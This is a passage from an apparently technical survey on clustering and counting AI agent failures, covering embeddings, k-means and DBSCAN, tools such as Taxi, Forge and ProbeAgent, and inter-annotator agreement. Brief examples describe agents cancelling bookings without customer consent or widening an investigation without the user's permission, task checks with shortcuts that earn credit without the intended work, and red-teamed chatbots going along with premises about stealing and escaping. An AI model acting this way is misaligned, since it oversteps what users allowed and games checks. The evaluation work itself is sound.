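Varying the causes reduced repetition but didn't clearly increase the number of bugs found, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive. The pass rates also don't show whether any rejected proposal would have led to a new bug.

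AFuzz and Igor count bugs differently. The undersized counter in V8 resembled one in an older bug report about a different compiler. AFuzz counts the two as separate bugs, and each received its own vulnerability number. Igor counts the same mistake in six font functions as one bug. Both choices are reasonable, but a single rule would change at least one of the counts.

### What carries over to agents

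Testers of AI agents can check their grouping methods the way Klees and colleagues checked crash signatures, though the crash-grouping methods themselves are harder to borrow. They can take failures whose causes they already know, then measure how often a method separates failures with the same cause and how often it groups failures with different causes. They should report both errors, because a method that puts every failure in its own group never makes the second kind.

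An agent that cancels a booking without permission usually leaves no useful call stack, because the software around the model worked as designed. A tester could use the last N steps of the transcript instead, but would again have to choose N. If the last two steps are looking up a booking and cancelling it, a signature based on them would group cancellations made without the customer's consent with cancellations that break the airline's rules. A larger N would include details of the conversation and could put almost every run in its own group.

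Coverage profiles have a similar problem. A harness runs much the same code whether the agent makes a good decision or a bad one. The difference arises inside the model, which has no written branches for a tester to record. Igor's approach may be easier to adapt, since a tester could keep removing parts of a task as long as the agent still fails. But a single success after removing a part wouldn't prove that part mattered.

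Agents' results also vary between identical runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had language models scan the same code for security flaws five times under the same conditions. Of the 161 findings that weren't on the reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five scans. Park and Yun reran the seeds behind 21 discoveries five times each. Their most thorough setup found 15 of the bugs again at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of the 105 reruns.

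This variation makes grouping by patch less reliable, because the method assumes that a crash will recur unless the patch stops it. In the web tasks that Luan and colleagues reran, a patch that did nothing would have appeared to stop about a third of the failures if each had been rerun once.

A patch for an agent may also be too broad to isolate one cause. A new instruction to the model can influence every decision it makes, whereas a null check affects only the runs in which a particular variable is null. Some changes to the harness are as narrow as a software patch, such as changing the setting that made ShortsMaker loop. Failures that stop when a developer changes that setting probably belong in the same group.

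## Grouping failures by similarity

Testers can group crashes by matching their signatures exactly, but most agent failures leave only text, and the same mistake rarely produces the same words twice. Testers therefore measure how similar these failures are and group the similar ones. They choose what will represent each failure, convert it into numbers, measure the distances between failures, form groups and name them. This method doesn't require categories fixed in advance, so it can reveal problems nobody expected. But a different choice at any stage except naming can change the number of groups.

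### Turning failures into numbers

A failure can be represented by its whole transcript, a single step or a written explanation of what went wrong. The transcript leaves nothing out, but most of it concerns the task rather than the mistake. A single step is more specific, but if the agent's mistake was never saving a report, no step shows it. An explanation can omit details such as names and amounts and describe only the mistake, as Huang and colleagues' records of each failure do. But a language model usually writes the explanation, and if it misreads the transcript, the failure will probably end up in the wrong group.

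An embedding model then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The model is trained to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Other models do the same for images.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. A cosine similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, so they have no similarity by this measure.

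Here are four failures with made-up embeddings of two numbers each.

| Failure | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A. Stops before saving the report | (5, 0) |
| B. Runs out of steps before saving the report | (4, 3) |
| C. Runs out of steps before sending the refund | (3, 4) |
| D. Sends the refund to the wrong customer | (0, 5) |

All four lists have length 5. For A and B, the formula gives (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / 25 = 0.8. B and C score 0.96, C and D score 0.8, and A and D score 0.

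### Forming the groups

The simplest common method is k-means, in which the tester chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A tester who asks for 100 groups will get 100, whether or not there are 100 distinct kinds of failure. Some programs try many values of k and stop when adding groups no longer makes them much tighter. K-means puts every failure in a group, even a failure that resembles no other.

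Density-based methods look for regions where failures are crowded together. In DBSCAN, the tester sets a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A failure with enough neighbours within that distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and DBSCAN labels all other failures noise. HDBSCAN tries a range of distances and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range, so it can find both tight and loose groups. With either method, the tester doesn't have to choose the number of groups, but the settings still affect it.

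Linking failures through their neighbours causes a problem called chaining. Suppose two failures in the table are neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.8. A then links to B, B to C and C to D, so all four form one group, even though A and D have nothing in common. Requiring two neighbours for a core point doesn't help, because B and C have two each. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves B and C together and A and D on their own. With k set to 2, the best k-means solution pairs A with B and C with D, which separates the two runs that ran out of steps. The same four embeddings can therefore give one, two or three groups.

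A language model can instead read two failures and judge whether they share a cause. This lets it use details that an embedding blurs, but comparing every pair among 1,000 failures takes 499,500 judgments. *PROBE*, which matches bug reports, therefore filters the pairs before a model compares them. The judgments may also conflict. If a model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, merging every match causes chaining again by putting A and C in the same group.

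Comparing each new failure with the existing groups saves computation. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a system that uses failures to improve an agent's instructions. For each imperfect run, a language model reads the task, the transcript and the feedback, then assigns the run to an existing failure mode, creates a new one or refines the description of an old one.

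The order of the failures can affect the result. If the first failure gets a broad description, later ones may join it when they should have started their own group. If the model rewrites a group's description, earlier members may no longer fit it. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) presents an experimental method that addresses the second problem. Once the categories have settled, a model uses the final descriptions to reassign every item it has read.

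Forge's instructions beat those from three other methods by an average of 4.9 to 8.8 percentage points across eight benchmarks. That result measures the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the failure modes match real causes.

### Naming the groups

In the simplest version of Taxi, a language model reads a few members from near the centre of each cluster, then names the cluster. The model doesn't see the other clusters, so it can give two clusters almost the same name. A name based on the centre may also be wrong for members at the edge.

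In a more careful version, a coding agent reads samples from the centre and edge of each cluster, and splits the cluster if the two sets seem to show different activities. A tool also flags pairs of clusters whose centres have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the agent decides whether to merge them. The agent names the clusters only after settling their membership, and checks all the names together. This should give clearer groups, but their number now depends on the agent's judgment as well as the embeddings.

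### From chatbot questions to neural network faults

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, clustered the failures found by an early automated search. One language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them as offensive. The researchers represented each of those questions by the average of its word embeddings and used k-means to group them into 100 clusters.

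One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or could steal anything and escape. The chatbot tended to go along with such premises, so Perez and colleagues suggested adding training examples in which a speaker rejects a premise. They did not test whether this change would fix the whole cluster.

Averaging word embeddings also discards word order. "The agent asked and then cancelled" has the same average as "the agent cancelled and then asked", although only the second describes the hasty airline agent.

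Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the number of clusters to estimate the number of faults. They took images that a neural network had misclassified and extracted 512 features from each with VGG-16, a pretrained image-recognition network. They added the correct label and the wrong one the network had given, compressed the features with UMAP and clustered the result with HDBSCAN.

More errors didn't mean more clusters. One network for reading handwritten digits made 9,270 errors, which formed 85 clusters, while a network for recognising objects made 2,880 errors, which formed 187. This shows that an error count reveals little about how varied the errors are. It doesn't show that the second network was worse, because the two had different tasks.

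Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose the settings by using two scores of how well the clusters separated and then checking the clusters by eye. They discarded the images that HDBSCAN labelled as noise, 3% to 9% of the misclassified test images. Some of these may have come from rare faults, so they treat the number of clusters as a minimum for the number of faults. But it is a true minimum only if no two clusters share a fault, and their retraining experiment couldn't rule out shared faults.

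### Checking clusters against known causes

Retraining a model is an indirect way to test clusters. For a more direct test, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, created failures with known causes and checked whether clustering could recover those causes. They used six networks designed for cars, with tasks such as detecting drowsy drivers and predicting steering angles.

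The researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. The nine alterations included blurring the image, darkening it, covering the driver's mouth with a mask and placing an unfamiliar object on the back seat. Not every alteration suited every network, which left 29 combinations of network and cause to recover. They also mixed in failures on unaltered images. They tried 99 combinations of image features, compression and clustering.

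Their two main measures were purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that come from its most common known cause. Coverage is the share of known causes that account for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. Their recommended combination of VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage.

Neither measure penalises a method for splitting one cause into many clusters, but the number of clusters containing altered images shows how much splitting occurred.

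| Image features and clustering method | Clusters | Known causes found, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, k-means | 19 | 17 |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97 | 25 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 174 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 |

A tester who treated each cluster from the recommended method as a separate cause would have reported 174 causes, six times too many. K-means produced 19 clusters, which is closer to the true number, but it missed 12 of the causes, so a nearly correct count doesn't show that the grouping is good. Attaoui and colleagues accept the extra clusters because engineers can look through a cluster quickly, while a missed cause could be dangerous. That makes sense for finding hazards, but the extra clusters would inflate a count of weaknesses.

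Rare causes were harder to find. The researchers repeated the test with varying numbers of images per cause. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the recommended method found it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. For k-means with VGG-16, the figures were 51% and 86%. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures. This matters for automated search because a search that keeps returning to one weakness will make all the others rare among the failures it finds.

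Purity depended heavily on the choice of features. Adapting the feature-extracting network to ordinary images from the same task lowered median purity from 80% to 40% or less. The adapted features probably captured differences between ordinary images, such as the direction of a driver's gaze, and missed the blur or darkness. Features based on which parts of an image had influenced the network's decision also did worse. They could make a blurred face with a shadow over the mouth look very different from one with a shadow over the eyes, although blur had caused both failures.

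The injected causes were also unusually easy to recognise, since all blurred images share a visible feature. Failures caused by an agent's habit of stopping too early may have no such feature in common. Blur and darkness are also triggers, and one weakness may have several triggers, so even 29 perfect clusters could overstate the number of weaknesses.

The recommended method did fairly well on failures that the researchers did not create. For three of the networks, it reached 87% purity and produced at least one cluster for every presumed cause. But the researchers inferred those causes from settings in the image simulator, such as a head angle near the boundary between two categories.

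### Cluster counts and "unique" failures in 2026

Researchers now use cluster counts to judge other testing methods. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues to compare ways of choosing test images. A selection counts as detecting a fault if it includes at least one image from that fault's cluster. By this measure, their own selection method improved the fault detection rate by an average of 18.3% over five others.

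They kept the original clustering settings, although one of their image collections, ImageNet, is much larger than those in the earlier study. They assessed the new clusters with the same scores and manual checks, but if clustering had still split one fault into six clusters, as happened with the known causes, a selection method could get credit for that fault six times.

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* measures its search tool, U-Fuzz, by how many "unique" failures it finds in a fixed number of runs, but gives no rule for deciding when two failures are the same. In 8,000 runs on a memory system called Mem0, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 unique failures, and random changes found 13.

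U-Fuzz builds on a test that makes the agent retrieve a new memory, or known memories in a new order. If the tester can't see what the agent retrieved, U-Fuzz builds on a test whose response has a cosine similarity below a set threshold to every earlier group of responses. These rules only guide the search and don't use failure results. U-Fuzz can't be counting unique failures by the kind of change it made to the request or memory either, because there are only six kinds and one system averaged 73 unique failures.

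The 45 failures on Mem0 could therefore come from 45 different weaknesses or only a handful. U-Fuzz's lead might also shrink if failures were counted differently, as AFLFast's lead over AFL nearly disappeared when Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead of unique crashes.

### Taxi: clustering the steps of agents

Taxi applies clustering to agents in everyday use. It embeds every step of every run and usually groups the steps with k-means. It needs a language model only to name the clusters, so it can handle millions of steps at low cost. Dar describes five problems that its users found this way.

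| What the steps in the cluster had in common | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing | A faulty tool reported no matches for valid search patterns |
| Work outside the area the user had specified | The agent widened its investigation without permission |
| Lookups of the same unchanging fact | The agent rediscovered the fact in every run |
| Attempts to use a missing tool, followed by giving up | The agent's environment lacked a tool it expected |
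| Nearly identical login errors | The agent's access token was no longer valid |

Many of the runs that showed the first three problems still completed their tasks, so a tester who had collected only failed runs would have missed much of the evidence. The clusters also showed how often each problem occurred, which is hard to see when reading one transcript at a time.

Dar calls these cases anecdotal and doesn't report how many clusters weren't useful or how many problems Taxi missed. He also acknowledges that long text is difficult to cluster, since a step may contain a large block of code that has little to do with the agent's behaviour. Good settings are hard to find, and old categories can become misleading as agents change. Taxi also doesn't yet handle multi-agent systems without modification.

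In a larger test, the groups depended heavily on how the steps were represented. Four agents reviewed 2,737 warnings from a security tool and decided which were real, producing 87,140 steps. When Taxi sorted the steps by tool and then clustered their embeddings, the 36 groups reflected the subject of the code, such as database queries or web redirects. When it used patterns in the text instead, the 29 groups reflected what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error.

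The groups based on subject were still useful. All four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on warnings about network security, but almost always right about code they identified as third-party or not in production. A developer could use this to decide which warnings a person should check, but it doesn't explain why the agents failed.

### Similar text, different causes

Taxi's cluster of empty searches shows why similar failures need a closer look. A search can return "no matches found" because the search tool is broken or because the thing searched for doesn't exist, and only the first points to a fault. The users found the broken tool by inspecting the cluster, not from the similarity alone.

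Whole runs can be similar because they share a task. In the security test, Dar recorded how often each kind of behaviour occurred in each run, then compared these profiles by cosine similarity. Runs by different models on the same warning scored 0.58 on average. Runs by the same model on different warnings scored 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs.

Whether a run succeeded or failed made much less difference. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and checked the same pattern, but one called the code vulnerable and the other called the warning a false alarm. A failed run can therefore look more like a successful run on the same task than like another failure with the same cause.

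### Different text, one cause

A single cause can also produce failures that look unrelated. Perez and colleagues' chatbot told versions of the same offensive joke in response to a question about the last time it laughed until its stomach hurt and another about something it was proud of learning. Clustering the questions would probably separate these failures. The researchers connected them by looking for phrases that often appeared in offensive replies, then traced the joke to the training text, where it occurred 546 times.

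Sometimes the shared cause is outside the agent. In the security test, all four agents disagreed with the official answer on 574 warnings, and 265 of these came from one repository. The official answers marked 5% of that repository's warnings as real, but the agents called 58% of them vulnerable, often citing code that does look open to attack. Dar suggests that the official answers may be wrong. A search of file paths revealed the pattern, whereas grouping the warnings by subject would probably have scattered them.

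Forge groups failures by the operation the agent left out. In one task, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. In another, it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, but it accepted only two of ten, again because it read only the first page. The tasks have few words in common, but Forge placed both failures under "incomplete paginated search".

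Such a description can still be wrong about whose fault the failure is. When a question-answering program was asked who played Marty McFly, it answered "Michael J. Fox". The benchmark's expected answer was "Michael Andrew Fox", so Forge recorded a failure to give the name in its required form, though many people would blame the benchmark.

Forge then writes new tasks that vary the conditions around each failure. One required another actor's full name, which kept the original difficulty. Another kept the same clues but required the actor's professional name, which made "Michael J. Fox" correct. Yuan and Qian use these tasks to improve the instructions, but a tester could use similar ones to check whether a group's failures share the described cause. If they do, the agent should keep failing on tasks that preserve the condition and do better on tasks that remove it.

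## ProbeAgent: 1,244 failures sorted into 565 groups

Huang and colleagues released ProbeAgent in November 2026. Like Forge, it writes new tasks around a failure, but it uses them to test its explanation of the failure. It also searches for failures and groups them, so one study covers every step from running benchmark tasks to counting failure modes. The researchers ran it on 22 configurations, each a model paired with a harness, and collected 1,244 failures.

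A single language model, GPT-5.6-sol, builds the test tasks, reviews them, explains the failures, compares them in pairs and describes the groups.

### Building tasks with reliable checks

ProbeAgent starts from existing benchmark tasks. It uses a task as a seed only if the success check can be inspected and the agent fails the task. As controls, a reference solution must pass the check and a run that does nothing must fail it. Many tasks don't qualify. None of twelve candidates from two versions of SWE-bench did, because the agent solved six and ProbeAgent couldn't build the other six.

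GPT-5.6-sol then writes variants of each seed. Each variant must keep the seed's question and required outcome, but in one, a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines became an unrelated code-editing task. Control runs can miss such a change because the new task could still have a working check and a matching solution, so ProbeAgent also compares each variant with its seed.

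Every draft goes through the control runs again, and then a separate session of GPT-5.6-sol reads the instructions and the check. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 drafts failed the control runs and the reviewer rejected another 638. The reviewer's most common complaint, in 565 rounds, was that a shortcut could earn credit without the intended work. The control runs can't reveal this because neither uses the shortcut. In 323 rounds the check didn't test the requested outcome, and in 255 it required something the instructions didn't mention.

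Published benchmarks have similar defects. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, which found that the official checks for 27 of the tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

Some defects also got past ProbeAgent's reviewer. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen environments (each a task with its files and check) by hand and found defects in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had ambiguous output formats where, for example, the check required spacing the instructions didn't specify. Because the sample is small, the true share of defective environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

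Of 940 failures, the researchers classified 95.0% as substantive, 3.1% as harness problems and 1.9% as format problems. These figures don't contradict the inspection, because an agent can guess an ambiguous format correctly. But a failure caused by a wrong expected answer would probably count as substantive too, since it concerns neither the harness nor the format, so 95.0% is an upper estimate of the share of failures that were the agent's fault. In nine environments that every tested agent failed, the reference solution passed, so those tasks were at least possible.

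### Testing an explanation with sibling tasks

GPT-5.6-sol first explains each failure in the four parts described earlier: error, stage, trigger and correction. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For example, if the report-writing agent totalled some invoices but stopped before saving the file, a sibling task might ask for a file of clinical results. If the agent again does the calculations but doesn't save the file, that supports the explanation.

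After building three siblings in a row, ProbeAgent has to explore the least-tested kind of task, which stops it from spending its whole budget on one error.

ProbeAgent gives a verdict only after testing at least three siblings. It attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. A sibling counts once even if several of its runs show the error, so one task can't determine the verdict alone. The same mechanism has to recur, but the label can differ, because GPT-5.6-sol might call the same mistake an "inconsistent timing artifact" in one run and an "invalid timing artifact" in another.

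The search proposed 239 explanations and had the budget to test 119.

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Recurred weakly | 26 |
| Never recurred | 48 |
| Too few siblings for a verdict | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about a fifth met the criterion and half never recurred. A plausible explanation of one run often fails to predict what the agent will do in the next task, which is a concern for any method that groups failures by their explanations without testing them.

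The explanation may still be right even if the error never recurs. Changing the sibling's setting may have removed the trigger, or the agent may make the mistake only occasionally. ProbeAgent runs each task three or six times. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of ten, and three siblings are run three times each, there is a 39% chance that the mistake won't appear in any of the nine runs.

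Recurrence across siblings can also show that an agent makes a mistake repeatedly, but not what triggers it, because every sibling contains the suspected trigger. Suppose ProbeAgent attributes a forgotten save to a long list of records. The agent may forget to save in every sibling, but it might also forget when the list is short.

### From explanations to groups

To group the failures, ProbeAgent joins the parts of each explanation into one text, converts it into an embedding and subtracts the average of all the embeddings in the collection. This can help because embeddings from the same model share a large common component, whatever the text is about, which makes unrelated texts look alike (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025, *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*). In that paper's tests on five models, subtracting the average improved scores by only 0.03 to 0.59 percentage points.

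Huang and colleagues tested the subtraction on 12 failures they had sorted by hand into three kinds. Before subtraction, the average similarity was 0.704 between failures of the same kind and 0.656 between failures of different kinds, which left little room to set a threshold between them. Afterwards, the averages were 0.027 and −0.135, a gap more than three times as large.

Subtraction can also change which failures look closest. The four made-up failures used earlier to explain cosine similarity have an average embedding of (3, 3).

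| Pair | What they share | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both leave the report unsaved | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B and C | Both run out of steps | 0.96 | 0 |
| C and D | Both get the refund wrong | 0.80 | 0.55 |

B and C were the closest pair and now have nothing in common. The effect is extreme because there are only four failures, but in any collection, the similarity of two failures depends on what else the tester has collected.

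ProbeAgent next decides which pairs of failures to link. GPT-5.6-sol judges whether the two failures in each of a sample of pairs are the same, and ProbeAgent uses the answers to set two similarity thresholds. The upper threshold is the lowest similarity above which the model calls at least 90% of pairs the same. The lower threshold is the highest similarity below which it calls at least 98% of pairs different. ProbeAgent links every pair above the upper threshold and none below the lower one. GPT-5.6-sol judges a pair in between only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Of the roughly 773,000 possible pairs among 1,244 failures, 8,655 needed a judgment, and stored answers from earlier runs covered most of those.

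The thresholds move as the collection grows. The upper one was 0.630 for 664 failures, 0.592 for 940 and 0.568 for 1,244.

Links alone would allow chaining, so ProbeAgent keeps a group only if it passes this test:

average similarity within the group ≥ highest similarity between any member and any outsider + margin

If a group fails the test, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links one by one until the group splits, then tests the smaller groups. A group with only one failure doesn't have to pass.

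The test is strict because it compares the average similarity within a group with the maximum similarity to any outsider. With a margin of 0.02, a group with an average similarity of 0.60 fails if one member has a similarity of 0.59 to one outsider. Splitting the group may not help, because the pieces then count as outsiders to each other and are often still similar. A weakness that appears in many different forms could easily be split into single failures.

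Finally, GPT-5.6-sol writes a description of each group that must fit every member and none of the 15 nearest failures outside it. It succeeded for 536 of the 565 groups. The same team's earlier method for single answers, *ProbeLLM*, compares failures at the edge of a cluster with similar questions that the model answered correctly. This gives more information about when an error occurs, because comparing failures with other failures shows only how the errors differ.

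### 23 groups or 665

Of the 565 groups, 361 contain only one failure. The other 204 groups hold 883 failures, or about four each on average, and the largest has 15. Only 27 groups contain failures from more than one configuration.

ProbeAgent counts each failure that falls outside any cluster as a group of one. *ProbeLLM* left between 32% and 51% of failures unclustered, depending on the model, and treated them as noise. Under that convention, ProbeAgent's 1,244 failures would form 204 groups instead of 565.

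The margin matters even more. Huang and colleagues varied it on a smaller collection of 961 failures as well as on the full one.

| Failures | Margin | Groups | Share that are singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 75% |
| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 94% |
| 1,244 | 0.02 | 565 | 64% |
| 1,244 | 0.05 | 659 | 75% |

Without the margin rule, the 961 failures formed 23 groups, one of which held 650 of them. The same failures can therefore give 23, 505 or 665 groups. Twenty-three is plainly too few, because a group that holds two thirds of all failures isn't useful, but there is no basis in the data for choosing between the higher numbers. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 for the full collection because it produced 27 groups shared between configurations, compared with 13 at 0.05. This is a sensible choice for finding errors that several agents make, but it doesn't make 565 a better estimate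 of the number of weaknesses than 659.

The model's judgments of individual pairs hardly affected the result. A version with one threshold and none of these judgments gave 500 groups instead of 505. Nearly all the separation came from the margin rule.

The researchers also sorted the 961 failures into eight fixed categories. One of these, "incomplete", held 264 failures, which ProbeAgent split into 163 groups. Some of the distinctions are clearly useful, since an agent that makes a plan and never acts on it needs different help from one that does the work but stops before delivering the file. But the groups average only 1.6 failures each, and most contain a single failure. A developer who wanted to know how many ways the agents leave work unfinished would probably want more than one category but fewer than 163 groups.

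The failures also come from a narrow range of tasks. Five seed tasks account for about 94% of the groups across the 16 configurations for which the researchers give a breakdown. One banking task produced 234 failures in 162 groups. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced this kind of banking task, in which an agent has to serve a simulated customer using 698 documents. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in those documents. An agent can fail such a task in many ways, but other seed tasks might have exposed quite different weaknesses.

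Only 161 of the 565 groups are linked to a sibling test, and only 33 of those are linked to a test that met the criterion for agent behaviour. Even 33 may be too many, because one test can support several groups if the runs behind it were sorted into different groups. The 404 groups with no link are untested, though, and some may well be recurring weaknesses.

Seven groups included more than one sibling test. In four of them, the tests gave different results, such as an error recurring reliably in one test and never in another. Seven groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but disagreement within a group suggests that it mixes different causes or that the tests are unreliable. Siblings could help determine which, since failures that reproduce one mechanism in different settings should be in the same group.

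### How accurate the groups are

Huang and colleagues tested the grouping by holding out a quarter of the failures and building groups from the rest. GPT-5.6-sol read each held-out failure and chose the group description that matched it, or answered that none did. It then compared the failure with one member of the chosen group. The two judgments agreed for 88.5% of the failures it had assigned to a group.

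This score has two problems. First, the same model supplies the judgments behind the thresholds, writes the descriptions, assigns the failures and confirms the assignments. If it consistently mistakes one kind of error for another, every stage will repeat the mistake and the agreement will stay high.

The other problem is that the score leaves out failures that matched no description. A method can split one weakness into ten groups without lowering its score, as long as each new failure matches one of the ten or none. The results on 961 failures show that the score depends little on the number of groups. Agreement was 91.8% with the margin rule. Without it, two thirds of the failures were in one group and agreement was still 78.0%, although a repeat evaluation gave 70.7%.

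Using a second frontier model to check the first would help less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, the three gave about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges with unrelated errors. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of frontier models increased the independent evidence, because the weaker models made different mistakes. The study didn't involve agent failures, but there is no obvious reason why judges would be more independent when they compare long explanations.

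GPT-5.6-sol is also one of the models under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Code grades most of the tasks in ProbeAgent's benchmarks, which limits this bias. The bias could still affect how GPT-5.6-sol explains failures, and a reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the builder may approve a flawed task.

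Human judgment is therefore the most valuable evidence in the study, but it covers only 30 failures. Two annotators read each failure with the description of its assigned group and a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted 28 and 26 of the assigned descriptions (90.0% on average), and each rejected 25 of the alternatives (83.3%). With a sample this small, a 90% acceptance rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 74% and 97%.

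The human check also used only failures that GPT-5.6-sol had matched with a description, which were probably the easier ones. Each annotator did not rule out five of the 30 alternatives. If a failure fits the descriptions of two groups equally well, the groups may be duplicates. The check supports the claim that most descriptions are accurate, but it can't show that the 565 groups represent close to 565 different weaknesses.

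### Why 35 groups and 6 groups are not a comparison

Under a harness called Terminus 2, the search collected 72 failures from the model GLM-5 and 11 from its successor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5's failures fell into 35 groups and GLM-5.2's into 6, roughly one group for every two failures in both cases. Because the search collected fewer failures from GLM-5.2, its lower group count doesn't establish that it has about a sixth as many weaknesses.

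The same pattern holds across the study's 22 configurations, where the number of groups and the number of failures have a correlation of 0.97. The group count therefore adds little to the failure count for ranking agents. The correlation is even stronger than the one between clusters and error rates in *ProbeLLM*.

The failure count in turn depends on ProbeAgent's search, which adapts its tasks to each agent and got further with some agents than with others. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 105 failures under Terminus 2, between 30 and 40 under each of three other harnesses, and none under Aider. Under Terminus 2, 46% of its runs hit the time limit, compared with 12% to 13% under the three harnesses with 30 to 40 failures. Some of the 105 failures may come from slow runs more than from poor decisions.

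Overlap between agents is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of related configurations, each differing only in model version or only in harness. Four of the nine shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of 181 unrelated pairs. Related agents may inherit each other's weaknesses, but the related pairs also started from the same four seed tasks, while many of the unrelated pairs probably had less in common. When the researchers excluded unfinished runs, one of the four pairs no longer shared a group.

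For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the agents the same tasks. They call this a replay, although each run starts from the beginning. They excluded sibling tasks, since ProbeAgent had designed those to make a particular agent fail, which left 18 matched runs per configuration on five tasks. The difference between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), but with so few runs, the newer model could still be considerably better.

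The ranking also changed on the shared tasks. Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, 22.2%, even though its own search had produced 87 failures in 52 groups, the fifth-highest failure count of the 22 configurations.

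## Failure taxonomies and how far annotators agree on them

ProbeAgent's groups came from the failures it collected, so a different collection would have given different groups. A failure taxonomy is a list of categories defined in writing before anyone sorts a new failure. An annotator, either a person or a language model, chooses the category that fits or decides that none does. Two teams can use the same list on different agents and compare the results, or have two annotators label the same failures separately and see how often they agree. But a fixed list can't reveal a kind of failure that its authors left out.

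### Building a list from transcripts

Researchers usually build a taxonomy by open coding. They read transcripts without a preset list of categories and write a short note on each thing that goes wrong. For the hasty airline agent, a note might read "cancelled the booking before the customer confirmed", and for the retail agent, "cancelled the order and then asked". The readers compare notes, group those that describe the same mistake, and give each group a name and a definition. These two notes might fall under a category named, perhaps, "acts before confirmation". The readers continue until they find no new categories in new transcripts.

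The number of categories depends on how readily annotators merge labels. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) state their rules in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*: they merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, warning signs or remedy, and kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or repair. They built their first list from 397 failures described in research papers. They then applied it to 1,196 failures from GitHub, where developers report and fix software problems, and added a type only when several records showed a mechanism that the list didn't cover. They rechecked earlier records after each change. The final list has 65 types in 16 families.

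Another team could follow the same rules and end up with a different number of categories, because people who do different jobs find different distinctions helpful. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) hold that there is no true taxonomy to recover from transcripts, so they avoid saying that they "infer" one.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who chose labels at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much better they do than that:

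κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is the share of items that both annotators gave the same label. The chance agreement pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each read 100 failed runs and decide whether the agent stopped too early.

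| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Ann: no | 5 | 65 |

Ann and Ben agree on 85 of the 100 runs, so pₒ is 0.85. Ann answers yes for 30% of the runs and Ben for 25%. By chance, both would answer yes for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the runs and no for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so pₑ is 0.60. That gives κ = 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

Now suppose the two annotators look for a rarer mistake. Each finds it in ten runs, but only five of those runs are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 runs, more than before, yet κ falls to 0.44 because two people who nearly always answer no will agree about 82% of the time by chance. Most failure modes are rare, so a high percentage of agreement can hide how seldom the annotators flag the same runs. On a widely used scale, a κ from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

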